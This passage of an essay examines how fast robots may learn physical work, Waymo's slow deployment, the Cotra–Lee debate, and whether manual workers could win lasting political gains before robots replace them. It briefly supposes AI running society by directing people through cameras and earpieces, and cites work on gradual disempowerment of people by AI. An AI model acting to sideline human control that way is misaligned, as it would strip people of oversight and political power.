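None of this helps if Goldberg is right that recordings of people are too imprecise. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with first-person video. They used software to estimate wrist and finger positions in each frame, then trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of the results. Each doubling of the data reduced the models' error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount. Real robots also improved at five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe.

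The estimated finger positions were noisy, as Goldberg would expect, but they were still useful in large enough quantities. The returns diminish, however, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of video reduced the error by about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The robots also needed some data of their own, so for most tasks Zheng and colleagues added 100 teleoperated demonstrations. The best version had also learned from 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. After this training, a robot could fold shirts 88 percent of the time with only one teleoperated demonstration of the new task.

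*λ0*, an October 2026 experiment with a humanoid, is further evidence that the type of human data matters. The robot trained on first-person recordings of hands in one stage and on recordings of whole bodies in another. Removing the whole-body stage reduced the robot's success by 40 percent, while removing the hand stage reduced it by 12.5 percent. A humanoid that has to walk and reach at the same time may therefore need recordings that a head-mounted camera can't provide.

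The most impressive results come from Generalist. Its GEN-1 model learned only from recordings of people at first, and then from about an hour of robot data for each task. On tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, it succeeded 99 percent of the time on average, compared with 19 percent for a model trained without the human recordings. One robot packed blocks 1,800 times in a row. Generalist admits that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 percent on every task, and that some jobs would require better than that.

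Precise work could require much more data. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole. When the hole was 10 millimetres wider than the peg, halving the number of failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With a hole 4 millimetres wider, it took nearly 40 times as many. Their formula implies that below a certain clearance, no amount of data would be enough.

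But this limit depended on the equipment. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist made it more precise, so a company can sometimes buy a better sensor instead of collecting more data. Xu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each test, without the broad preparation that helped GEN-1 so much. Their result is a good reason to expect trouble with precise assembly, but it doesn't show that every model would need the same amount of data.

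### The Humanoid Olympics

The clearest public test of these methods began in September 2025, when the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and filmed himself doing them. He chose tasks that he thought would require better touch, precision or finger control than robots had. By 22 December, Physical Intelligence had completed ten of them. The table lists all 15, with notes on the five that the company didn't complete.

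| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics did this) | Self-closing push door with a lever (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks (Sunday Robotics did this) | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
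| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Wash peanut butter off its own hand | Scrub a greasy pan |

Some reports credit Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks because its robot also peeled an orange. The robot needed a tool to do it, which the rules forbid, so the company didn't count that task. The robot also picked the key up from a table, although Holson had wanted someone to drop it into the robot's hand. He later listed that harder version as unclaimed.

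Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, so they judge how hard they are pressing with a knife by watching the blade bend and the bread squash.

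Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of new data for most tasks, according to its paper *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The robots succeeded on 52 percent of attempts and completed 72 percent of the steps on average.

One objection to Goldberg is that robot models usually start from a vision-language model, so they have already learned from much of his 100,000 years of text and images and can recognize a teapot before they ever move one. But in this experiment, when Physical Intelligence gave the new data to an ordinary vision-language model that had never learned from robots, the model failed every task. So text and images aren't enough, although the robot data that made the difference was tiny by Goldberg's standard.

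If nine hours of data per task were enough, covering 10,000 different tasks would take 90,000 hours, or about ten years of data. But Holson warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to require ten times as much data. Three such steps would raise the total to about 10,000 years. The data shortage Goldberg describes would then remain, unless what a robot learns from one task helps it with the others.

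Holson's rules also allow the robots to take ten times as long as he did. By the arithmetic in Epoch AI's comparison, a robot that worked 20 hours a day at the slowest permitted speed and failed half the time would replace less than a fifth of a worker.

In January 2026 Holson published a harder set. Several of the new tasks require quick movements, which none of the original ones did:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
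|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up spilled ketchup | Hammer in a nail | Throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Find page 67 in a paperback while holding it | Sort a hand of playing cards |
| Whole body | Carry a table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and buckle up |

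Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, says current robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". By August 2026 his post still listed no winners, although robots had completed most of the original set of tasks in under four months. The lack of winners may be partly because companies had moved on to other tests. But at least one task, hammering nails, does seem to be hard. Humanoids struggled with it at a competition that August, though they broke sprint records, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

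### Learning a task from one demonstration

If every new task required hours of new training data, robots would spread slowly even after they became good at a few jobs. In 2026 several companies therefore worked on robots that could do tasks they had not been trained on.

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a model that can combine skills it learned separately. When asked to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions, and the company could then train it to give itself those instructions. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings of a robot with an air fryer, both showing the fryer being closed, and some material from a public dataset.

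π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 60 to 80 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones. It also folded shirts using a large industrial robot that had no laundry data, and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced human operators controlling that robot managed 80.6 percent on their first attempts at the task. This is a comparison with people working through a clumsy machine, though, and anyone folding the shirts by hand would presumably have done better.

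Ai and colleagues admit that "unfamiliar" is hard to define with so much training data, because similar movements may appear under another label. This hardly matters to a customer as long as the robot can do the job, but it does matter for predicting whether the robot could do a job that resembles nothing in the data.

π0.7 also learns from failed attempts, because the company labels each recording for quality, speed and mistakes. Adding poor recordings improved the model when it had these labels and could make it worse when it didn't. That strengthens Goldberg's plan, since working robots produce plenty of failures as well as successes.

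In August, Generalist and Skild AI both announced models that can copy a task from one demonstration without further training. The results are in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* and Skild AI's announcement of its S1 model:

| System | What it had for each new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist's GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% of attempts |
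| Generalist's GEN-1.5 | Five minutes of demonstrations, with brief training | 83% of attempts |
| Skild AI, video prompt | One video | 66% of steps |
| Skild AI, written prompt | Written instructions only | 9% of steps |
| Skild AI, written prompt with training | 2,000 demonstrations by teleoperation | 86% |

GEN-1.5 did short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking the lid off a jar. S1 attempted tasks of up to ten minutes, including potting a plant and cooking pancakes. The robot began work on the plant 11 minutes after filming of the demonstration started. Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said the robot flipped the pancake even though the company had found no example of flipping in a search of millions of hours of its data (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

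Skild AI's 66 percent sounds better than Generalist's 59 percent, but it counts steps, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the rest. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66 percent of the time, the robot would rarely finish without help:

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016, or under 2 percent

This is too pessimistic if the robot can retry a failed step, which S1 often does. The test also used models trained on at most 100,000 hours, a small part of the company's data. Even so, Pathak said that S1 was "not quite" ready for homes.

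Robots can now learn easy tasks from a few minutes of data, but the reported figures don't yet show that the data needed for a hard task has fallen a hundredfold. The amount used to learn a new task was nine hours in December 2025, one hour in April 2026, and five minutes or less in August. However, these figures come from different companies, the success rates range from 52 to 99 percent, and Generalist's August tasks were much simpler than making a sandwich.

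### What would show that the shortage is closing

Almost all these success rates come from companies testing their own robots, usually on tasks they picked themselves. Holson's challenge is better evidence because an outsider chose the tasks. But Physical Intelligence collected data for each task beforehand and ran the trials itself.

Reports from customers are less detailed. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence quoted a customer that said packing robots had become faster and more reliable with each new model, though it still employed people to intervene remotely. More independent results may come soon, because in October Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets outside users run its latest models on their own robots.

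A convincing test would use tasks an outsider picked at random, in buildings the company had never seen, and would count only whole tasks the robot finished without help. If the success rate rose from around 70 percent to 99 percent as companies added data, the shortage would clearly be easing. If it stayed at 70 percent after a tenfold increase in data, Goldberg would have a stronger case for relying on conventional engineering, at least until robots learn more from each example.

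Commercial use would be even better evidence. Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University, said in OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) that the real measure of progress is humanoids doing economically valuable work on their own for hours in warehouses and factories.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but in early 2026 he said at least six, which means 2032 or later. If AGI arrives in late 2029, the gap could be short even for housework, though six years is only his minimum. He expects much of the remaining time to go into making robots reliable and safe enough to sell.

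## Driverless cars: from working prototype to wide use

Driverless cars have already been through much of what Holson expects for home robots. Engineers had impressive prototypes by 2015, but the cars are still not in wide use. This makes them the main precedent for a long deployment lag.

### The predictions of 2015 and 2016

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, told a TED conference that his 11-year-old son was due to take his driving test in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen (BBC, *TED 2015*, 2015).

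That gave the team until about September 2019. The project later became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). So the technology was only about a year late. But Urmson's son would still need a licence today, because nobody sells a fully driverless car and the taxis run only in some cities.

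In August 2016 Ford promised that a car with no steering wheel or pedals would carry ride-hailing passengers by 2021 (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). Ford missed that date, and its BlueCruise system still requires an alert driver. A month later John Zimmer predicted in *Lyft Co-Founder* that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021 Waymo's public driverless service still covered only Phoenix. Lyft also expected private car ownership to "all but end" in major American cities by 2025 (Fortune, 2016), but it remains common there.

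These predictions were much more accurate about when driverless taxis would exist than about when most people would use them. A prediction in 2016 that a company would be carrying the public in driverless cars by 2021 would have been right.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo says it operates in 13 parts of the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company provides more than half a million rides a week.

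Growth has slowed, though. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. eWeek suggested they could reach a million by early 2026 if this continued. Instead, the next doubling took up to 19 months. The rapid growth in humanoid production could slow in the same way.

The cars themselves are very safe on city streets. Over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. IIHS independently found 81 percent fewer, using data from 2021 to 2024. But Waymo's cars drove only about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, while people in the same places drove 222 billion, about 4,400 times as many.

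Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has had much more trouble. It began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (June 2026), the cars could drive into construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

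Despite the corrections, there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. Nobody had been hurt, but on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere.

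Waymo also issued two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A software update had already fixed this problem. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's only fix so far is to keep its cars off freeways.

### Where the years went

Waymo's history can be divided roughly like this:

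| Obstacle | What happened | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Google worked on it from 2009 and had impressive prototypes by about 2015 | Capability lag |
| Rare situations | They took until 2020 in the first city and remain unsolved on freeways | Deployment lag |
| Law | California restricted freeway driving twice in 2026 | Deployment lag |
| Cost | Waymo introduced a cheaper taxi in 2026 | Deployment lag |
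| Fleet building | Waymo had 4,488 vehicles after six years of public service | Production lag |

These periods overlap, and the boundary between ordinary driving and rare situations is debatable. The journalist Timothy B. Lee says Waymo's software was already handling 99 percent of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long the next improvements would take.

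The recalls give examples of the remaining cases. The December 2025 recall involved cars that set off again before a school bus had finished letting children on or off (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The May 2026 recall involved cars that slowed down but didn't stop for flooded lanes on fast roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Most drivers know what to do in these situations, but engineers have to think of each one or wait for it to happen.

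Showing that a car is safe also takes time. In Waymo's areas, people have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. If a new driverless car were exactly as dangerous as a person, the chance of its driving *m* million miles without such a crash would be:

*e*^(−0.21*m*)

If driverless cars had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, they would have a 5 percent chance of going about 14 million miles without one. A company would therefore need that many miles without a serious crash to be fairly confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving 200 miles a day would take two years to cover that distance, while a thousand would take ten weeks. But a larger fleet also endangers more people if the cars turn out to be unsafe. New software can make the old evidence less relevant too, which is why Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT,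 told Sataua that Waymo's record is difficult to interpret.

Equipping and maintaining driverless taxis is a bigger obstacle to expanding the fleet than building ordinary cars. American plants make about a million cars a month, enough to match the fleet's 4,488 vehicles in a little over three hours, so a shortage of ordinary factories can't be the reason it is so small. Waymo long relied on modified Jaguars, and by August 2026 it had only about 300 of its cheaper model, the Ojai, in service, according to *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

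### Cotra and Lee on how long AI will need people

Lee uses this history in his Asterisk debate with Ajeya Cotra about when AI will be able to maintain and expand its own industry without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Both count from the date of the debate, not from the arrival of AGI.

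Lee's favourite example is the delivery robot made by the company Starship, a box on wheels that is much simpler than a car and travels along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, Lee saw these robots working well and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't think they needed a major technical breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, reliability and low profit margins caused the delay.

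He expects humanoids to have the same problems. An early prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He therefore allows 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and at least 100 million cheap, repairable robots. This includes the time to manufacture them, so adding the whole production lag would count that time twice.

Cotra replies that humanoids' main weakness is probably their AI, not their bodies, and she thinks the same was true of driverless cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful. She also asks whether, once production of good robots was doubling every year, people could reasonably extend that trend as they do for solar panels. Lee agrees that costs would then fall predictably. But a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week still wouldn't be worth buying, however many the factory could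 make.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few tasks. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with people doing the rest. Those people would have to be in many different places, such as a particular mine in Chile, so he thinks industry would still need tens of millions of them. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. She expects companies to train AI on chip-factory workers' unwritten skills because automating that work would be profitable, and she thinks general-purpose AI could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

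Lee accepts that AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He hopes people would refuse, which would give them a lot of leverage.

Cotra says she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines didn't take over more of the work of making chips and power. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. Lee says the wait would probably be shorter if humanoids quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands stayed poor.

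On these tests, results in 2026 have somewhat favored Cotra. Robots have learned short tasks from a single demonstration, so progress has not stagnated, and companies shipped more than twice as many humanoids in nine months as in all of 2025. But most of those humanoids went to entertainment, research and data collection. Lee's argument depends on how many keep working at real jobs without constant repairs, and there is little public data on that.

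### Humanoids at work

The humanoid robots already in use support Lee's view that deployment takes a lot of work. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse, one at a time, and put them into a chute for delivery workers. Each item took around 40 seconds, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

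Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each product the warehouse added. The company said this took five minutes per product, so a thousand would take about 83 hours. That is a nuisance, but it wouldn't stop a warehouse from buying the robot. Each new site and each new kind of job usually needs a lot of preparation too, which is the larger difficulty.

Companies therefore look for work that varies too much for conventional machines but not too much for current AI. Many humanoids move fairly rigid objects, turn packages the right way round, pack boxes or fold clothes. This range may widen soon. Rhoda AI, a robotics company, says it is preparing more than 100 uses in factories and warehouses. The head of Generalist says new surroundings are no longer much of a problem for its robots, but a robot trained to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might still fail if the backpack had buckles.

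Preparation is expensive. Historically, the price of a robot has been well under half of what a customer pays to put it to work. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 and everything else costs $60,000. If the price of the robot halves, the total falls by only a fifth:

$20,000 + $60,000 = $80,000

Robots that learn quickly could reduce the larger part of the cost, so AI may do more than cheaper motors to make robots affordable. However, working out why a neural network failed can be difficult, which adds a cost that conventional robots don't have.

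### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Waymo's cars have to deal with school buses, police officers and road crews because they share the road with the public, which a factory can keep out. A closed factory would still have surprises, such as a part arriving bent, but a wheeled robot that can't handle one can usually stop and wait, whereas a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

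Factories also have plenty of experience with robots. Candelon and Asséo report that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. Most of these robots do repetitive work that suits conventional automation, so they are weak evidence about humanoids, but factory owners are clearly willing to buy robots that work.

Other robots' mistakes are also often less deadly than a driverless car's. A robot that drops a parcel costs its owner a few dollars, so a company can start using it while it is still unreliable. Waymo had to make its cars extremely reliable before it could remove the driver. This advantage mostly disappears in nursing, and it may also be smaller wherever robots meet the public. Reimer thinks people expect machines to be safer than humans, and that driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" if companies want to expand.

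Testing could be faster as well. An employer who wanted evidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million working hours would need about three million hours without an injury, by the same calculation as for cars. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take 150 days to reach that total, and ten thousand would take 15. The employer could start using the robots inside an enclosure before the test was over.

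The most important difference is that AGI could do much of the engineering. Waymo's engineers found strange cases in recordings, recreated them in simulation and corrected the software, and AGI could do all of this faster. It could also replace the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck. Waymo had fixed the problem with hand signals before it filed the recall, which shows how quickly a software fix can reach a whole fleet.

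Closed lanes are a less encouraging example. Waymo took about two months to make its first corrections, and new incidents followed within about ten weeks of the return to freeways. AGI might have found better corrections or noticed in simulation that the first ones were inadequate. But Waymo would still have had to convince California's regulators, who could have wanted evidence from real roads.

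Machines that share software also share faults. Police can punish a single driver for ignoring an officer, but if a fault in Waymo's software makes a car do the same, every car in the fleet needs a recall. If one AI model controlled most of a country's robots, a single serious fault could stop them all at once. Employers might want to keep some human workers, or a second kind of robot, until they trusted the first.

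### What the precedent implies about the deployment lag

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote recently that teaching robots to handle objects now feels like self-driving did in 2015, according to Understanding AI. If we take that literally and again assume, for illustration, that AGI arrives in late 2029, robots would follow this schedule:

| Stage | Driverless cars | Robots | Time after AGI |
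|---|---|---|---|
| First public service without a person in control | 2020 | 2031 | 1 to 2 years |
| Service in more than a dozen areas, with important limits | 2026 | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |
| Wide use | Not yet | After 2037 | More than 7 years |

On this schedule, deployment alone would make the gap at least middle-length for work among the public, such as nursing and serving in shops. Brooks's ten-year rule gives a similar answer. But both estimates are based on engineering done by people. If AGI halved the time remaining when it arrived, robots would reach Waymo's present position in 2033 instead of 2037, and the deployment lag could fit within a short gap.

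Driverless cars are a much weaker precedent for robots in closed factories. The five years from good prototypes to the first public service are probably a better guide than the 11 years to Waymo's present position. Even five may be too many, because factory robots would face no traffic and could start work before they were fully reliable. In this example, three of those five years would also pass before AGI arrived.

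Driverless cars don't show how long it will take to build a robot that can wire a house, because driving needs no dexterity. A robot that doesn't yet work even in the laboratory hasn't reached the stage driverless cars had reached in 2015, so its progress from working prototype to wide use would start later.

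## How long workers' leverage must last to change politics

If robots spread as slowly as driverless taxis have, people will still do most manual work for years after AI takes over nearly all office work. During those years, manual workers could use their leverage to demand a share of the wealth that AI produces, or more control over their governments.

But the leverage would be temporary. A pay rise won during the gap would last only until a machine took over the job. Manual workers would have to win any more lasting gains while rulers still needed them, and in a form rulers couldn't easily take back. The order of automation matters only if the gap lasts long enough for them to do this.

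The worry behind this argument is that governments treat people well largely because they need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states came to offer schooling and political rights because they depended on their citizens' work, taxes and military service, and that AI could end this dependence without a sudden takeover. They say little about which jobs will go first. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to replace junior office staff, then managers and eventually perhaps executives, with general-purpose robots arriving later than AGI. Until those robots arrive, people might still earn wages from manual work, just as oil states still pay people to extract oil.

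### Why people with temporary power demand institutions

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poor people, who would then tax them, because the elites feared revolution and had no less damaging way to prevent it. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

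In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor can't revolt, but occasionally, perhaps during a depression or after a lost war, they can. The elite can respond by paying them or by giving them the vote. Paying them is cheaper, but the elite has no reason to continue once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. The vote is a more believable promise because it lets the poor set taxes in later years, when they can no longer threaten a revolt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes the elite's inability to make a believable promise to keep paying as a commitment problem.

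The model shows how much a promise is worth. Suppose the elite pays the poor an amount *N* in every year when they could revolt, and the chance of such a year is *q*. If people discount the future at 5 percent a year, payments that start in a dangerous year are worth:

*N* × (1 + 20*q*)

If the poor could revolt one year in ten, the elite's promises would be worth 3*N* to them. With the vote, they would receive *N* every year, which is worth 21*N*. But if they could revolt every other year, the promises would be worth 11*N*, and the poor might settle for that.

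So the model predicts that people who can often threaten their rulers are less likely to get the vote, because they can rely on being paid. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Germany's rulers created a welfare state but kept real power away from parliament until 1919, while Britain and France extended the franchise.

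Manual workers in a long gap could make the same bargain as German workers did, with a worse result. They could stop production in any year, so yearly payments would look dependable. But they would lose their leverage for good when the gap ended, whereas German workers were still needed in 1919. Payments that stopped after a ten-year gap would be worth about 8*N*, well short of 21*N*.

The weakest assumption in the model is that rulers can't take the vote away. In France, all men could vote by 1849, but a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power a year later. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, themselves mention military coups in Latin America that aimed to reduce redistribution. They argue that excluding voters is hard once political parties have formed. But it is hard partly because people can strike or revolt, and they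 could no longer do so effectively once workers lost their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect that this would make civil liberties easier to roll back. They also think elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to write laws and explain them.

Rights would be safer if they rested on shared values rather than on leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing attitudes mostly explain why British women got the vote, but they don't think values explain why poor men did. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratised much later than Britain and France. They also note that women's votes didn't shift much money from rich to poor. A permanent share of the income from AI would do so, which seems to put it closer to the cases in which rulers gave way only under pressure.

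### How long past reforms took

The history in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* gives two very different answers to how long workers need:

| Country | Whole process | Length | One decisive push | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | First Reform Act (1832) to votes for all adults (1928) | 96 years | Founding of the Reform Union (1864) to second Reform Act (1867) | 3 years |
| Germany | Revolution of 1848 to Weimar Republic (1919) | 71 years | Collapse of the army (August 1918) to Weimar Republic (1919) | About 1 year |
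| Sweden | New parliament (1866) to parliamentary democracy (1918) | 52 years | Defeat of a suffrage bill (1917) to its success (1918) | About 1 year |
| France | Revolution of 1830 to Third Republic (1870) | 40 years | Fall of the monarchy (1848) to votes for all men (1849) | About 1 year |

By the shorter measure, workers could win a major reform within a short gap, but even a long gap might be too short by the longer one. Most of the short pushes also had help from an earlier war, revolution or economic crisis, and from years of organising and arguing beforehand. Britain's first Reform Act came after two decades of riots and still left about 97 percent of people without a vote.

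Workers in the past could also try again after a failure. The Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, failed to win it in the 1830s and 1840s, but British workers could campaign again in the 1860s because factories still needed them. If the gap between cognitive and physical automation is short, workers might get only one attempt.

The benefits of political reform took even longer to arrive. About 40 percent of British ten-year-olds were in school in 1870, and all were by 1900. Britain introduced health and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914, about four decades after the second Reform Act. If workers won new political rights during a short gap, most of the benefits would have to come after workers had lost the leverage that won them those rights.

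Reform can spread between countries faster than this. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. A successful general strike in one country during the gap might likewise lead governments elsewhere to make concessions early.

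Studies of more recent movements are less encouraging. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that peaceful ones succeeded more often than violent ones, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. But Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001. Chenoweth's figures in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* show that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones. Participation in the average movement also fell, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2000s.

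Numbers seem to affect speed as well. Films For Action (2026) describes a study in which campaigns with high participation were more likely to win quickly, and passes on the advice that activists may do better to build broad support before they start protesting in public. This would be difficult advice to follow in a short gap, when every year of preparation would use up a year of leverage. Workers would need to have organised already. (Most of these campaigns were trying to overthrow a government or free a territory, so they are only a rough guide to how long it takes to win a share of AI's profits.)

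### When it pays rulers to wait

Rulers who expect workers to lose their leverage soon can wait. To illustrate how the length of the gap might affect their choice, suppose that disruption by manual workers costs rulers 10 percent of output a year until the gap closes. Rulers could stop the disruption with a permanent concession, such as a fund that pays every citizen, which costs 5 percent of output a year. They discount the future at 5 percent a year.

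A cost of 5 percent a year for ever is then worth:

5% ÷ 0.05 = 100% of a year's output

Waiting out a gap of *T* years costs:

10% × (1 − 1.05^(−*T*)) ÷ 0.05

| Length of the gap | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | Wait |
| 5 years | 43% | Wait |
| 10 years | 77% | Wait |
| 15 years | 104% | Concede |
| 30 years | 154% | Concede |

The balance tips at about 14 years. On these numbers, rulers would wait through any short gap and nearly any middle one.

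Rulers also have a third, cheaper option, which is to pay workers the same 5 percent a year and stop when the gap closes. Over a ten-year gap, this would cost them 39 percent of a year's output, half as much as the disruption. Acemoglu and Robinson describe this kind of promise, and rulers would prefer it however long the gap was. Workers would get something permanent only if they refused the temporary payments, which would be hard for people who needed the money.

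The 14 years depend heavily on how much damage workers can do:

| Yearly cost of disruption | Gap at which conceding becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| 5% of output | Never |
| 6% | 37 years |
| 10% | 14 years |
| 20% | 6 years |
| 50% | 2 years |

The higher figures could apply if countries were racing to build robot industries. Binder points out in AI Frontiers that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A strike that delayed the first robot factories by one year could therefore leave a country with half its rival's output. The workers building those factories might win a permanent concession even in a short gap, but they would have to win it early, because each factory they finished would make them less necessary.

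A concession of 5 percent is not large by historical standards. British taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although some of the increase paid for the First World War.

The sum leaves out growth, among other things. If output doubled ten times after the gap, 5 percent of today's output would be only 0.005 percent of the new total, so rulers could easily afford to promise everyone a fixed income. A permanent *share* of output would become very valuable, and rulers who expected such growth would be much more reluctant to grant one. Drago and Laine add that the growth needed to pay for a generous basic income will probably come only with general-purpose robots. Workers would therefore have leverage during the gap, while governments had limited money, and would lose it by the time governments had more. They might do best to ask for something that costs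 little at first, such as shares in AI companies.

The example also assumes that workers can keep up the disruption for as long as the gap lasts, but few people can go without wages for years. If workers gave up after three years, rulers would lose only 27 percent by waiting, even in a 30-year gap.

Nor would rulers know how long the gap was going to be. Imagine that they think it equally likely to last 2 years or 30. The average is 16 years, which is past the tipping point, but the average cost of waiting is 86 percent, so they would still wait. Waiting becomes even more attractive if they expect to learn the answer after two years. They would pay 19 percent for those two years, and then face an even chance of having to concede at a cost worth 91 percent today:

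19% + ½ × 91% ≈ 64%

When forecasts of the gap range from two years to several decades, rulers have a good reason to put off a decision.

Elected politicians might be less patient than this, which would help the workers. With a discount rate of 10 percent, conceding becomes the better choice for a government if the workers' leverage will last more than about 7 years, instead of 14, because most of the cost of a permanent concession falls on later governments.

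### How easily employers could replace strikers

Manual workers would be the last people employers needed, but each might be easier to replace than they are today. Drago and Laine expect some displaced office workers to move into manual trades. AI could also tell these newcomers what to do, step by step, as in Forethought's first stage of the industrial explosion. A strike by electricians is a serious threat if training a replacement takes two years, but employers can hold out much more easily if a former accountant, with AI giving instructions through an earpiece, can do most of the job after three months.

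In the waiting example, if replacement workers undid half of the disruption, its cost would fall from 10 percent of output to 5 percent. Rulers would then never find it cheaper to concede than to wait, however long the gap lasted.

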